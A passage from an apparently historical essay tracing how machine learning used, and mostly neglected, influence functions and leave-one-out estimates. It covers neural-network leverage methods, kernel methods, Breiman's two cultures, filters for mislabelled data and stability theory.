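| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
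| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 19.0 | 100 |

The objection hardly matters for an ordinary example, but it is serious for the most influential ones. Hansen and Larsen's estimate falls short of the true error by a fraction u², where u is the example's leverage. The shortfall is 1 per cent at a leverage of 0.1 and 25 per cent at 0.5. The average leverage in a sunspot network with 43 weights would be 43/209, or about 0.21, which gives a shortfall of 4 per cent. At a leverage of 0.9, the estimate captures less than a fifth of the true error.

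Monari and Dreyfus proposed the formula that regression analysts already used,

error on the removed example ≈ eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the same leverage as u. They were careful to say when it applies to a network. The training loss must be close to quadratic around the minimum, the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops must be negligible, and removing the example must move the weights only a little. Earlier authors, they complained, had expanded the network's output only to first order. In that expansion the second derivatives never appear, so those authors had overlooked them "instead of neglecting it knowingly".

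A model with a single weight shows how accurate the formula can be when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a quantity grows by a constant factor a each year, so that it equals aˣ after x years. If it measures 3 after one year and 6 after two, least squares gives a ≈ 2.471. The first measurement has a leverage of 0.04. When the model is fitted without it, the error on that measurement is 0.5505, and the formula predicts 0.5504. The second measurement has a leverage of 0.96. Without it, the model fits the first measurement exactly, so a = 3, the prediction for the second year is 9 and the error is 3. The formula predicts an error of 2.72. The true squared error is therefore 9, compared with 7.4 from the formula and 0.57 from Hansen and Larsen's estimate.

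Monari and Dreyfus knew the statistical literature. They cited Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper on the empirical influence function, which Koh and Liang would cite 17 years later. They also pointed out that the off-diagonal entries of the leverage matrix can estimate the effect of deleting pairs of examples from a linear model, and called the extension to nonlinear models an open problem. An earlier version of their paper was subtitled *Performing Leave-one-out Without Leaving Anything Out*.

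Monari and Dreyfus treated a high leverage as a reason to choose another network, whereas Cook would have gone back to the data to find out what was unusual about that row. The leverages add up to p, the number of weights, so Monari and Dreyfus read hᵢ/p as the share of the network's weights used to fit example i. A leverage close to 1 meant that the network had used almost a whole weight to fit one example. They trained each candidate network on the available data, picked a minimum of the training loss by its predicted leave-one-out error, and then preferred the network whose leverages clustered most tightly around the average, p/n.

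Monari worked for the steelmaker Usinor, and the pair used the method to build a network that predicted the quality of spot welds from measurements made during welding.

### The dispute with Rivals and Personnaz

Monari and Dreyfus (2002), in *Local Overfitting Control via Leverages*, developed this into a complete method for choosing a network. The method compares networks of different sizes, and networks of the same size that reached different minima in training. Two years later, Isabelle Rivals and Léon Personnaz, who worked at the same engineering school in Paris, published a long criticism of it in *Neural Computation*.

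Both pairs used the formula eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) to estimate the effect of removing an example, but they disagreed about how to detect networks with redundant weights. In such a network, different combinations of weights give nearly the same outputs, the Gauss–Newton matrix is nearly singular, and confidence intervals computed from it are worthless. According to Rivals and Personnaz's *Jacobian conditioning analysis for model validation* (2004), Monari and Dreyfus checked whether the computed leverages lay between 0 and 1 and added up to p. Rivals and Personnaz preferred the condition number of the matrix of derivatives gᵢ, which measures how close its columns come to being redundant, and rejected any network for which this number exceeded 10⁸.

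Rivals and Personnaz supported this with a simulation in which they trained networks on 50 noisy points from a known curve and tested them on 500 others. A network with two hidden units had a condition number of 840 and a largest leverage of 0.865. With three hidden units, the condition number was 2.1 × 10⁹, far above their limit, but the largest leverage was only 0.881 and both leverage checks were passed. They concluded that the leverage checks had failed to detect an unusable network. It was unusable for confidence intervals, but its predictions on the test points were somewhat better than the smaller network's.

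Rivals and Personnaz also criticised how Monari and Dreyfus measured their method's performance. In one comparison, the chosen networks' error on test data exceeded the unavoidable noise by 126 per cent. After discarding 3 per cent of the test examples as outliers, Monari and Dreyfus also gave a figure of 27 per cent, which they compared with other methods' results on complete test sets. Rivals and Personnaz called the second figure meaningless. If they described the comparison accurately, their objection is sound, because dropping the hardest examples for only one method favours that method.

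Oussar, Monari and Dreyfus (2004), in their *Reply to the Comments*, rejected the criticism of the leverages. They claimed that its theory relied on flawed reasoning and that its numerical examples contained errors, and they offered seven counter-examples inspired by real data. They argued that selecting networks by condition number would reject valid models and accept overfitted ones. The exchange gave readers little reason to think that leverages could be useful for studying the training data, because it dealt with rounding errors in the leverages and with the choice among networks that had at most a handful of hidden units.

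### Why the method stayed in a small circle

Few others took up the calculation. *Generalization through the Lens of Leave-one-out Error* (2022) describes leave-one-out error as popular in statistics but "largely overlooked" in deep learning. None of the researchers in this section explained why their method had not spread, so any explanation is an inference. Some of the obstacles do appear in their papers.

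One possible reason the method was little used is that the Hessian took too much time and memory to compute. Møller (1993), in *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix*, wrote that computing the whole matrix was often not worth the time and memory it required. Pearlmutter, who independently found the same way to multiply by the Hessian without forming it, said that even storing the Hessian was difficult for a large network. Monari and Dreyfus cited neither of them in 2000, and their networks were small enough that they had no need to. The time and memory required may well explain why nobody extended the method to larger networks, but they cannot explain why other people with small networks ignored it, especially since Hassibi and Stork had pruned a network of more than 5,000 weights.

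Redundant weights also hindered its growth. Monari and Dreyfus advised discarding any network in which the matrix of derivatives did not determine all the weights. A network with a single output and more weights than examples always fails that test. It can usually fit every example perfectly, so every residual is 0, every leverage is 1, and the formula eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) becomes 0/0. The estimate can become unreliable even with far fewer weights than examples. In one simulation in Rivals and Personnaz's 2000 paper, with 30 training examples, going from 10 weights to 13 lowered the training error slightly, from 0.0081 to 0.0071, but raised the estimated leave-one-out error from 0.024 to 43. Such an estimate is a clear warning against the larger network, but not a believable measure of its error. Damping would have kept the leverages below 1, but the estimate would then have depended on the constant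 added.

Local minima made the estimates hard to check. Rivals and Personnaz warned that their results hold only at the lowest minimum of the training loss, and that larger networks are more likely to get stuck in another one. In one set of simulations, they trained each network from 5 to 30 different starting points and kept the best result. Doing the same for every deletion from a data set of 200 examples would take between 1,000 and 6,000 trainings. This made the estimates more attractive, but anyone who tested them by retraining only once per deletion could land in a different minimum and see a change that had little to do with the missing example. No one in this group said that such failures had discouraged people from using the estimates, so local minima are a plausible but undocumented reason for their limited use.

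The method's purpose probably limited its appeal most. All these authors wanted the leave-one-out error to choose a network, which could be done more simply by training on part of the data and comparing errors on the rest. Rivals and Personnaz themselves said that the error on an independent set could replace the leave-one-out estimate, and that most neural network studies reported only an average error of that kind. In 2004 they added that a separate test set is usually not available in real life. This was true of their own industrial problem, which had 69 examples, but a researcher with thousands could easily spare some. With more data, the training error also needed less correction. In their simulation with 200 examples, the chosen network had an estimated leave-one-out error of 0.0098 and a training error of 0.0085.

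Choosing a network requires only the average over all the examples, so the individual terms of that average were of little interest. For the sunspot series, Hansen and Larsen's method produces 209 separate estimates and averages them into one. *Model and variable selection for nonlinear model design* (Dreyfus, 2005) still presented methods for choosing models and input variables with little computation. Rivals and Personnaz came closest to examining the data itself. In the plots for their 2004 paper, they marked every training point with a leverage above 0.5 and noted that some lay at the edges of the input range and one at a bend in the fitted curve. With four hidden units, two of the marked points had leverages above 0.999 because the fitted curve had bent to pass through them. Rivals and Personnaz took this as evidence that the network was too large.

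## Influence functions in kernel methods, 2000 to 2014

Kernel methods, which became popular in machine learning in the 1990s, avoid both local minima and redundant weights. They predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The widely used Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the bandwidth σ is large. The fitted function has one coefficient for each training example:

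f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x).

Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where λ is a positive constant and ‖f‖ measures the size of the function. The support vector machine is a kernel classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero when an example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Examples with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors, and deleting any other example does not change the fit.

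With a convex loss, the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. If the loss is also twice differentiable, the penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so the Hessian is always invertible. Damping also adds a constant to the curvature, but here the constant is part of the original objective. The model should therefore have been less of an obstacle to using influence functions in kernel methods than in neural networks.

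### Proving that a method is robust

*On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) applied Hampel's influence function to kernel classifiers and gave conditions under which it exists and is bounded. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) did the same for regression.

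Their derivation uses the fact that a kernel is an inner product. Each input x has a list of features Φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and K(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The fitted function is linear in these features. For a loss with two derivatives, the influence of a point z = (x, y) on the fitted function f is

−2λH⁻¹f − L′(y, f(x)) H⁻¹Φ(x),

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction and H is the Hessian of the penalised objective. The second term is the usual −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss on z. The first term appears because Hampel's definition takes weight away from the other data as it adds z, which makes the penalty relatively stronger.

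Only the second term depends on z, so the influence is bounded if L′ and Φ(x) both are. The length of Φ(x) is the square root of K(x, x), which is always 1 for the Gaussian kernel. For squared loss, L′ is proportional to the residual and therefore unbounded, but for logistic loss its absolute value never exceeds 1. With a Gaussian kernel, squared loss therefore leaves the estimate as vulnerable to an extreme response as the mean is, while logistic loss gives it some of the median's robustness.

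A further theorem does not require second derivatives and applies to finite data. If the slope of the loss never exceeds c, then changing one of n examples in any way moves the Gaussian-kernel prediction at any input by at most 2c/(λn). Christmann and Steinwart simulated 101 points near the line y = x, with x from −5 to 5, and moved one point to (−2, 100). The fit with squared loss changed much more than the fit from support vector regression, whose loss ignores small errors and grows linearly for larger ones. With their setting of λ = 0.05 and a slope of at most 1, the theorem limits the change in the support vector fit to about 0.4, however large the moved point's response is.

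The protection works better against extreme responses than against extreme inputs. In regions with little or no training data, a single new point can determine the fit. Christmann and Steinwart showed this by adding points at x = 100, far from all the others.

Their results help an analyst choose a loss and a kernel before seeing any data. Like Hampel, they wanted to know the worst effect any possible point could have, so they had no reason to compute the influence of particular training examples.

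### Leaving out one example

In *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (2008), Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens evaluated the influence function at training examples to choose λ and the bandwidth by leave-one-out error without fitting the model n times for every candidate setting.

"Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function" (2008) treats deleting an example as a negative amount of contamination. Hampel's mixture is (1 − ε) times the data plus ε times a point mass at zᵢ. Setting ε = −1/(n − 1) reduces the weight of zᵢ to zero and raises every other weight from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and the 10 lies 6 above it, so the estimated change from deleting the 10 is −6/4 = −1.5. This estimate is exact because the higher weights restore the curvature lost with the deleted example. In a regression,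 examples contribute different amounts of curvature, so the first-order estimate is still approximate.

Debruyne and colleagues therefore added the higher-order terms of the Taylor series, which involve the second, third and later derivatives with respect to ε. In general these become complicated quickly, but for squared loss each follows from the one before. The fitted values are Ay, where y is the list of responses and A is an n × n matrix computed from the kernel. Let Vₖ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the kth-order influence of example j on the prediction at xᵢ. Then

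Vₖ₊₁ = (k + 1) A Wₖ,

where Wₖ is Vₖ with its diagonal entries multiplied by 1 − n.

The diagonal entry of A for example i is its leverage hᵢ. In the series for the prediction at xᵢ after deleting that example, each term is roughly hᵢ times the previous one. The terms therefore add up to about the first term times 1/(1 − hᵢ), the same factor as in linear regression, and the first k terms give about 1 − hᵢᵏ of the total. Five terms give 97 per cent of the change at a leverage of 0.5, but only 34 per cent at 0.92. A narrow bandwidth moves the leverages towards 1, and Debruyne and colleagues found that the plain series then converged slowly. Their final method uses five terms and estimates the rest of the series with the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ).

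Debruyne and colleagues tested their approximation on 50 noisy points from a sine curve. With λ fixed and the bandwidth varying, it differed from the exact leave-one-out error by 0.00003 on average and by at most 0.00018, while the error was above 0.1. The older shortcut, dividing each residual by 1 − hᵢ, is not quite exact here because deleting an example also changes the balance between the data and the penalty. It differed from the exact error by 0.0004 on average, more than ten times as much. Debruyne and colleagues acknowledged that this made no practical difference to the choice of bandwidth.

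The same was true of real data. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 random splits, with the settings chosen using each method. For the rows marked "with outliers", Debruyne and colleagues added large noise to ten training examples. The last column uses Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, with the cut-off also chosen using the influence method.

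| Data | Training examples | Exact leave-one-out | Residual shortcut | Influence, squared loss | Influence, Huber's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 450 | 10.58 | 10.58 | 10.58 | 10.79 |
| Boston, with outliers | 450 | 37.54 | 37.54 | 37.54 | 12.78 |
| Ozone | 150 | 13.91 | 13.92 | 13.91 | 13.94 |
| Ozone, with outliers | 150 | 78.78 | 78.78 | 78.77 | 16.74 |
| Servo | 140 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
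| Servo, with outliers | 140 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.46 |

For squared loss, influence functions were accurate but unnecessary. They were more useful with Huber's loss, where the fitted values are not a fixed matrix times the responses and the residual shortcut is harder to apply. However, most of the improvement in the last column comes from using Huber's loss, and exact leave-one-out with that loss would presumably have found similar settings, but more slowly.

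### The corner in the hinge loss

Huber's loss has no second derivative where the quadratic and linear parts meet. Debruyne and colleagues ignored this, reasoning that a residual has zero probability of falling exactly on that point. The hinge loss lacks even a first derivative at y f(x) = 1, and the same reasoning fails there because training a support vector machine places some of the support vectors exactly at that point.

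The problem appears in a machine with a single weight w, where f(x) = wx. Suppose that every training example has x = 1 and y = +1, and that the penalty is 0.05w². Below w = 1, the average loss falls by 1 for each unit of w, while the penalty rises by at most 0.1. Above w = 1, only the penalty changes, so the minimum is exactly at 1. Counting one example slightly more doesn't move the minimum, so the true influence is zero. The usual formula has no single answer because the loss has a corner at w = 1. Given the penalty's curvature of 0.1, the formula yields an influence of 10 if it uses the slope just below the corner, which is −1, and 0 if it uses the slope just above.

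Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, replaced the ordinary derivative in Hampel's definition with a weaker one. An ordinary derivative is linear in the step, but a Bouligand derivative need only scale with the step's length, so its values for opposite steps need not be opposite. For example, |x| has no ordinary derivative at 0, but its Bouligand derivative there maps a step h to |h|. The Bouligand influence function is the rate of change of the fit in this weaker sense, and where it exists it equals Hampel's. They proved that it is bounded for many kernel regressions whose loss has a corner, including support vector regression. The specific losses they worked through were all for regression and did not include the hinge loss.

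In *Efficient Approximation of Cross-Validation for Kernel Methods using Bouligand Influence Function*, Liu, Jiang and Liao (2014) used influence functions to choose settings for kernel methods. Cross-validation with t folds splits the data into t equal parts and leaves out one part at a time. In Hampel's mixture, leaving out a part means setting ε = −1/(t − 1), which is −1/4 for five folds, a much larger step than deleting one example. They trained the model once, then used the Bouligand influence function and its higher-order versions to estimate the t fits that each leave out one part.

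The 2014 method could not handle the standard support vector machine, even though the Bouligand derivative was meant for losses with corners. In *Fast Cross-Validation* (2018), Yong Liu, Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the method required a differentiable loss. It also inverted an n × n matrix, they wrote, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Their new version rounded off the corner of the hinge loss and approximated the matrix from a random tenth of its columns. On the Abalone regression data, it ran about 27 times as fast as ordinary tenfold cross-validation. If the share of columns stays at a tenth, the work still grows with n³, but it is about a hundredth as large.

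### Tools made for the support vector machine

By 2014, people who used support vector machines had already had two other leave-one-out methods for more than a decade, and neither of them needed the hinge loss to be smooth. Vapnik and Chapelle (2000), in *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines*, introduced the span of a support vector. For a machine without a constant term, and if the set of support vectors stays the same, this is the distance from the support vector's features to the nearest combination of the other support vectors' features. Deleting support vector p then lowers yₚf(xₚ) by exactly

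aₚSₚ²,

where Sₚ is the span and aₚ is here the size of the coefficient. The value of Sₚ² is 1 divided by a diagonal entry of the inverse kernel matrix for the support vectors at the corner. The machine misclassifies the deleted example if aₚSₚ² exceeds yₚf(xₚ).

In a simple example, two support vectors with label +1 lie at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the kernel is the ordinary inner product. Each has coefficient 0.625, so f = 1 at both. The distance from (1, 0) to the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8, so the formula predicts that removing (1, 0) lowers f there by 0.625 × 0.8² = 0.4. Retraining on the second point alone gives f = 0.6 at the first, as predicted.

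Deleting a training example often changes the set of support vectors, so in practice the formula is an approximation. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, tested the formula on 7,291 images of handwritten digits, split into 23 sets of 317, and on a breast cancer data set with 200 training examples. The predicted error closely followed the test error as the settings varied. Computing the spans took about as long as training.

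Cauwenberghs and Poggio (2000) removed the approximation. Their algorithm deletes an example by gradually lowering its coefficient to zero. Meanwhile, the coefficients of the support vectors at the corner change at constant rates that keep those examples exactly at the corner. When an example joins or leaves this group, the algorithm calculates new rates. The rates are derivatives, as in an influence function, but the solution moves in a straight line between these recalculations, so the method avoids the failure of the single derivative in the five-point regression.

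By 2000, there was an exact algorithm for finding the effect of any training example on a popular classifier, but few people used it. In *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (2006), Laskov, Gehl and colleagues described its acceptance in machine learning as "somewhat marginal" and knew of no successful practical application. They blamed this partly on the lack of a good implementation. They also reported that each step takes on the order of n² operations. The original program used deletion only to compute the leave-one-out error.

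### Cost and demand

Kernel methods replace the p × p Hessian with an n × n matrix, so the memory and computation required depend on the number of examples. For the 7,291 digit images, the matrix has about 53 million entries and takes up 213 MB. For 55,000 images, it would take up 12 GB, and inverting it would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. These are heavy demands for computers of the early 2000s, but they apply to the method as a whole, not only to computing influences. Debruyne and colleagues pointed out that, with squared loss, fitting the model already produces the inverse that the influence function needs, so anyone who could train the model this way could also compute the first-order influences.

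The corner in the hinge loss made influence functions hard to apply to support vector machines, the most popular kernel method. It does not explain why researchers rarely used influence functions with squared or logistic loss, or why they continued to use leave-one-out tools for support vector machines only to choose settings.

Kernel models may also have seemed to need no further explanation, though no one in this literature gives that as a reason. The prediction is already a sum with one term per training example. The size of a term is not the example's influence, though the two are easy to confuse, because refitting the model without that example changes the other terms, which partly makes up for the loss. The first of the two support vectors above contributes 0.625 to its own prediction, but deleting it lowers the prediction by only 0.4.

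Debruyne and colleagues came closest to studying the effects of particular examples. They plotted how a point at x = 5 would alter the fitted sine curve. The effect was greatest near the point and had almost vanished by x = 8. They used the plot to show that a narrow bandwidth makes a fit unstable. Their calculation for the Boston data also produces a 450 × 450 table, V₁, which gives the influence of each training example on the prediction for every training example, including itself. The leave-one-out error requires only the diagonal entries. The other entries show which houses affected the prediction for a given house, but Debruyne and colleagues used them only to calculate the next term of the series.

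## Why machine learning rarely asked which examples mattered

Debruyne and colleagues computed their table of influences only to choose a good bandwidth and penalty. Like most machine learning researchers, they wanted to predict new data accurately, which could explain why the field neglected influence functions even for small logistic regressions.

### Two ways to judge a model

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known account of this attitude in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided data analysts into two cultures. Data modellers assume that a particular random process, such as a linear regression with noise, produced the data. They estimate its coefficients, check the fit with residuals and statistical tests, and interpret the coefficients as facts about the world. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it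 by its error on a test set. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers. Algorithmic modelling had grown since the mid-1980s, mostly outside statistics, among young computer scientists, physicists and engineers who worked with neural networks and decision trees.

Cook's diagnostics suit data modellers, who interpret their coefficients and so need to know whether a single odd row has distorted one. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described the opposite case in a comment printed with Breiman's article. He had fitted a logistic regression with 162 coefficients, only one of which was statistically significant. He kept the model because it predicted well on the usual test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. Since he did not interpret the coefficients, he had no reason to find out which customers had shifted them.

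When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Cook would probably have asked which rows had changed the tree, but Breiman called the behaviour instability and dealt with it by averaging. His random forests grow many trees on altered versions of the data and combine their predictions by vote. On a letter-recognition task with 15,000 training examples, a single tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of the test set and a forest 3.4 per cent. Averaging also tends to weaken the effect of any one example, which would leave less for a diagnostic to detect.

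Breiman wanted to learn from his forests which variables mattered. To measure a variable's importance, he shuffled its values among cases that a tree had not seen and recorded how much the error rose. For 155 hepatitis patients described by 19 variables, this method singled out variables 12 and 17. A forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for a forest with all 19 and 17.4 per cent for logistic regression. In all his examples, he scored the importance of variables, never of individual cases.

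David Cox was one of two eminent statisticians who objected to the emphasis on prediction. He preferred to start from a scientific question rather than from data, and he thought predictive success should not be the main basis for choosing a model. He wanted parameters with a clear meaning in the subject being studied. He also noted that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10 per cent. A test set drawn from the existing data cannot check such a prediction. Cox also suspected that poor data and study design limit conclusions more often than weak analysis does, which is a good reason to examine individual observations.

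Bradley Efron wrote that prediction "by itself is only occasionally sufficient". He gave the post office as an example of where it is sufficient, since any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly will do. Handwritten digits were also a popular benchmark in machine learning, and nobody sorting mail needs to know which training image helped a model recognise a 7.

Algorithmic modellers did sometimes care about the quality of data. In his rejoinder, Breiman recalled going through thousands of pages of documents to find the sources of error in a proposed adjustment to the 1990 United States census. He had to decide whether to trust particular figures, and he examined them as closely as Cook had examined the year 1951.

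### Shared data and a common score

Donoho (2017) attributed much of machine learning's success to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. An organiser publishes a training set with a label for each example and keeps a test set secret. Competing teams submit prediction rules, and a referee scores each rule automatically on the test set. DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, adopted the system for machine translation in the late 1980s and later for tasks such as fingerprint recognition. In Liberman's experience, error rates under this system fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements.

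The system makes algorithms comparable by giving every team the same training data. A team may drop examples it distrusts, but it gains only if its score improves. Listing the most influential examples does not by itself raise the score. Errors in the training data also hurt all the teams, so a team can win without finding them. The rules create these incentives, but that does not prove that any particular researcher responded to them.

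Plentiful data also removed the main practical reason for deleting examples, which was to estimate a model's overall error. Plutowski, Sakata and White (1993), in *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE*, proved that the average delete-one error of a neural network is an unbiased estimate of its expected error when trained on one example fewer. They expected the method to appeal mainly where training data were scarce.

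### Finding mislabelled examples

Some researchers did study individual examples, usually because they suspected the labels were wrong. In *Computer Aided Cleaning of Large Databases for Character Recognition*, Matic, Guyon and colleagues (1992) used a trained classifier to pick out suspicious characters for a person to check. In *Discovering Informative Patterns and Data Cleaning*, Guyon, Matic and Vapnik (1996) connected this with the search for informative examples. A character that the classifier predicts badly may be garbage or a rare form that the classifier needs to learn, and a person has to decide which.

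John Denker, who co-wrote the 1992 paper, had helped invent the pruning method Optimal Brain Damage two years earlier. His group therefore knew how to work with a network's Hessian, but to clean data it relied on how badly the classifier predicted each example.

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, automated the decision to discard an example. As Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003) explain, the method trains several classifiers on part of the data and uses them to predict the labels in the rest. A consensus filter discards an example only if every classifier disagrees with its label, while a majority filter discards it if more than half disagree. Brodley and Friedl tested both filters, and a third based on a single algorithm, on five data sets prone to labelling errors. Filtering significantly improved accuracy when up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong.

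Brodley and Friedl found that consensus filters discard fewer good examples than majority filters but keep more bad ones. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and that each of three classifiers independently disagrees with 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the right ones. The consensus filter would discard about 1 good example and keep 49 bad ones, while the majority filter would discard 25 good examples and keep 10 bad ones. Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so neither filter would do as well in practice. They recommended consensus when data are scarce and a majority vote when data are plentiful.

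A filter can detect a wrong label without measuring its effect on the model. One mislabelled image among thousands of similar, correctly labelled ones is easy to detect, but removing it hardly changes the fit. A correct example in a sparse region may affect the fit far more. But for someone who only wants a cleaner training set, a filter has advantages over an influence function. It works with decision trees and other models that have no useful derivatives. With the data split into ten parts and three algorithms to train, it requires 30 fits, however many examples there are.

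Smith and Martinez trace filtering back to 1972, the year of Jaeckel's memorandum on the infinitesimal jackknife. They also note that most learning algorithms tolerate some noise because they avoid overfitting, which meant many users could leave wrong labels uncorrected. Demand for information about individual examples was therefore modest, and simpler tools met much of it.

### Bounding the effect of any example

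Learning theorists instead studied deletion to understand generalisation. If removing any one example hardly changes a model, the model cannot have memorised its training data, so its training error should be close to its error on new data. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) made this argument precise and traced the approach to work by Rogers and Wagner in 1978, a year after Cook published his distance measure.

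Their strongest condition is uniform stability. Let S be a training set of n examples and S₋ᵢ the same set without example i. An algorithm has uniform stability β if

|loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S₋ᵢ| ≤ β

for every possible S, every i and every example z. Replacing one training example with another is a removal followed by an addition, so it changes the loss on any z by at most 2β.

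Now let G be the error on new data minus the training error, and let M be the largest possible loss. Replacing one example changes the error on new data by at most 2β. It changes the training error by at most 2β + M/n, where M/n allows for the one term that now belongs to a different example. G therefore changes by at most 4β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a result from probability theory, limits how often a quantity of this kind strays far from its average:

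probability that G exceeds its average by ε or more ≤ exp(−2ε² / [n(4β + M/n)²]).

The average of G is at most 2β. If β falls in proportion to 1/n, as Bousquet and Elisseeff require of a stable algorithm, the bound on G shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* give β = C²/(λn) for a linear model trained on n examples with a penalty of (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of the coefficient vector, no input is longer than C, and the slope of the loss is at most 1. If C = 1, λ = 0.1, the loss is between 0 and 1, and there are a million examples, then β is 0.00001, and with 95 per cent probability the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most about 0.05. With 10,000 examples the limit is about 0.5, which is too weak to be of much use.

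β limits the effect of deleting an example in the worst case over all possible data sets. It can therefore be calculated without looking at any training examples, and it has the same value for every example in a data set. The actual effects can differ greatly. In a support vector machine, for instance, deleting an example that is not a support vector has no effect. Stability theory made deletion a central idea in machine learning, but its purpose was to guarantee accuracy on new data.

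### Training without second derivatives

The preference for predictive accuracy also changed how people trained models. The usual statistical algorithm for logistic regression calculates second derivatives at every step, so the matrix that an influence function needs is already available when fitting ends. Stochastic gradient descent never calculates this matrix. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on one training example or a small batch, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces that loss.

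*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2008), by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, explained why a method as crude as stochastic gradient descent suits large data sets. A model's error on new data depends on how far training stops from the minimum, on the limits of the model and on the finite sample. When examples are so plentiful that computing time runs out first, minimising the training loss very precisely wastes time that could go to more examples. The number of stochastic steps needed to reach a given test error does not grow with the size of the data set. Second-order methods need fewer steps, but for p parameters each step takes at least p² operations instead of p.

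This argument is sound if test error is the goal, but the standard derivation of influence functions requires a model trained to the minimum of its training loss. A researcher in 2010 who wanted to know an example's influence had to compute second derivatives that training had not required, for a model that might not have reached that minimum. The obstacles of computation and demand were therefore connected, because people who cared only about test error chose training methods that made influence functions harder to compute.

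### New questions in the 2010s

As data sets grew, researchers increasingly bought labels from online workers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites work from 2008 and 2011 on this practice. The ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, released in 2009, depended on such workers. The standard check was to ask several people to label each item and compare their answers, which does not require a trained model. Researchers also continued to work on cleaning data. *Active cleaning of label noise* (Ekambaram, Fefilatyev and colleagues, 2016) found that about 99 per cent of the mislabelled characters in two data sets became support vectors of a two-class support vector machine, so a person could look for errors among the support vectors alone.

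Crowdsourcing is thus weak evidence of a demand for influence functions. Research on data poisoning is stronger evidence, because an attacker who adds harmful training examples has to know how each one will change the model. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published such an attack on support vector machines. They used the derivatives from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's exact algorithm for adding and deleting examples to calculate how the fitted machine would respond to a new point. The mathematics had been available for over a decade but had little practical use until researchers needed it for poisoning attacks.

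Demand for explanations grew after 2012, when a neural network with about 60 million parameters won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Nobody could tell from its weights why it made a particular decision. By the end of 2013, researchers were using gradients to map which pixels had most affected a network's decision. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around the input. That year DARPA also announced a research programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions.

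Most of these early explanations concerned the input, just as Breiman's importance scores concerned the variables. But they made it respectable to ask why a model had produced a particular output, and the training data are an obvious place to look for an answer. The timing fits the explanation from demand, since the new interest arose a few years before Koh and Liang's paper, but it does not settle the matter because software and hardware improved over the same years.

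De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked on a problem in which each training example had a clear meaning. Each was a decision by staff at a child maltreatment hotline about whether to investigate a call, usually made by one person. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions and used influence functions to estimate how much each staff member's past decisions had contributed to a prediction. They inferred that staff would agree about a case if a confident prediction depended on many people's decisions, but not if it depended on only one or two people's. Test accuracy alone could not have distinguished these two situations.

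### How far lack of demand explains the delay

We can only infer from what machine learning researchers did that they lacked interest in influence. Lack of interest explains why they seldom used influence diagnostics on small logistic regressions better than the other two explanations do, but researchers who didn't know about the diagnostics would have behaved in much the same way. Many of the young computer scientists and physicists whom Breiman described may never have read a book on regression diagnostics. A citation study could help separate ignorance from indifference by checking whether machine learning researchers who cited Cook or Pregibon also used the diagnostics. Monari and Dreyfus did both, so ignorance cannot explain every case.

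The history of causal inference poses a different problem for the explanation. There, and in the wider field of semiparametric statistics, influence functions flourished from the 1990s onward, although the statisticians who used them were not looking for influential observations. They used the functions to build better estimators. Suppose an analyst wants T, the average outcome if every patient received a treatment. The plug-in method fits a model m(x) of the outcome for treated patients with characteristics x and averages its predictions over all patients. Any systematic error in m then carries over to the estimate. To first order, the average of the influence function over the data corrects this error:

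corrected estimate = average of m(xᵢ) + average of aᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/e(xᵢ),

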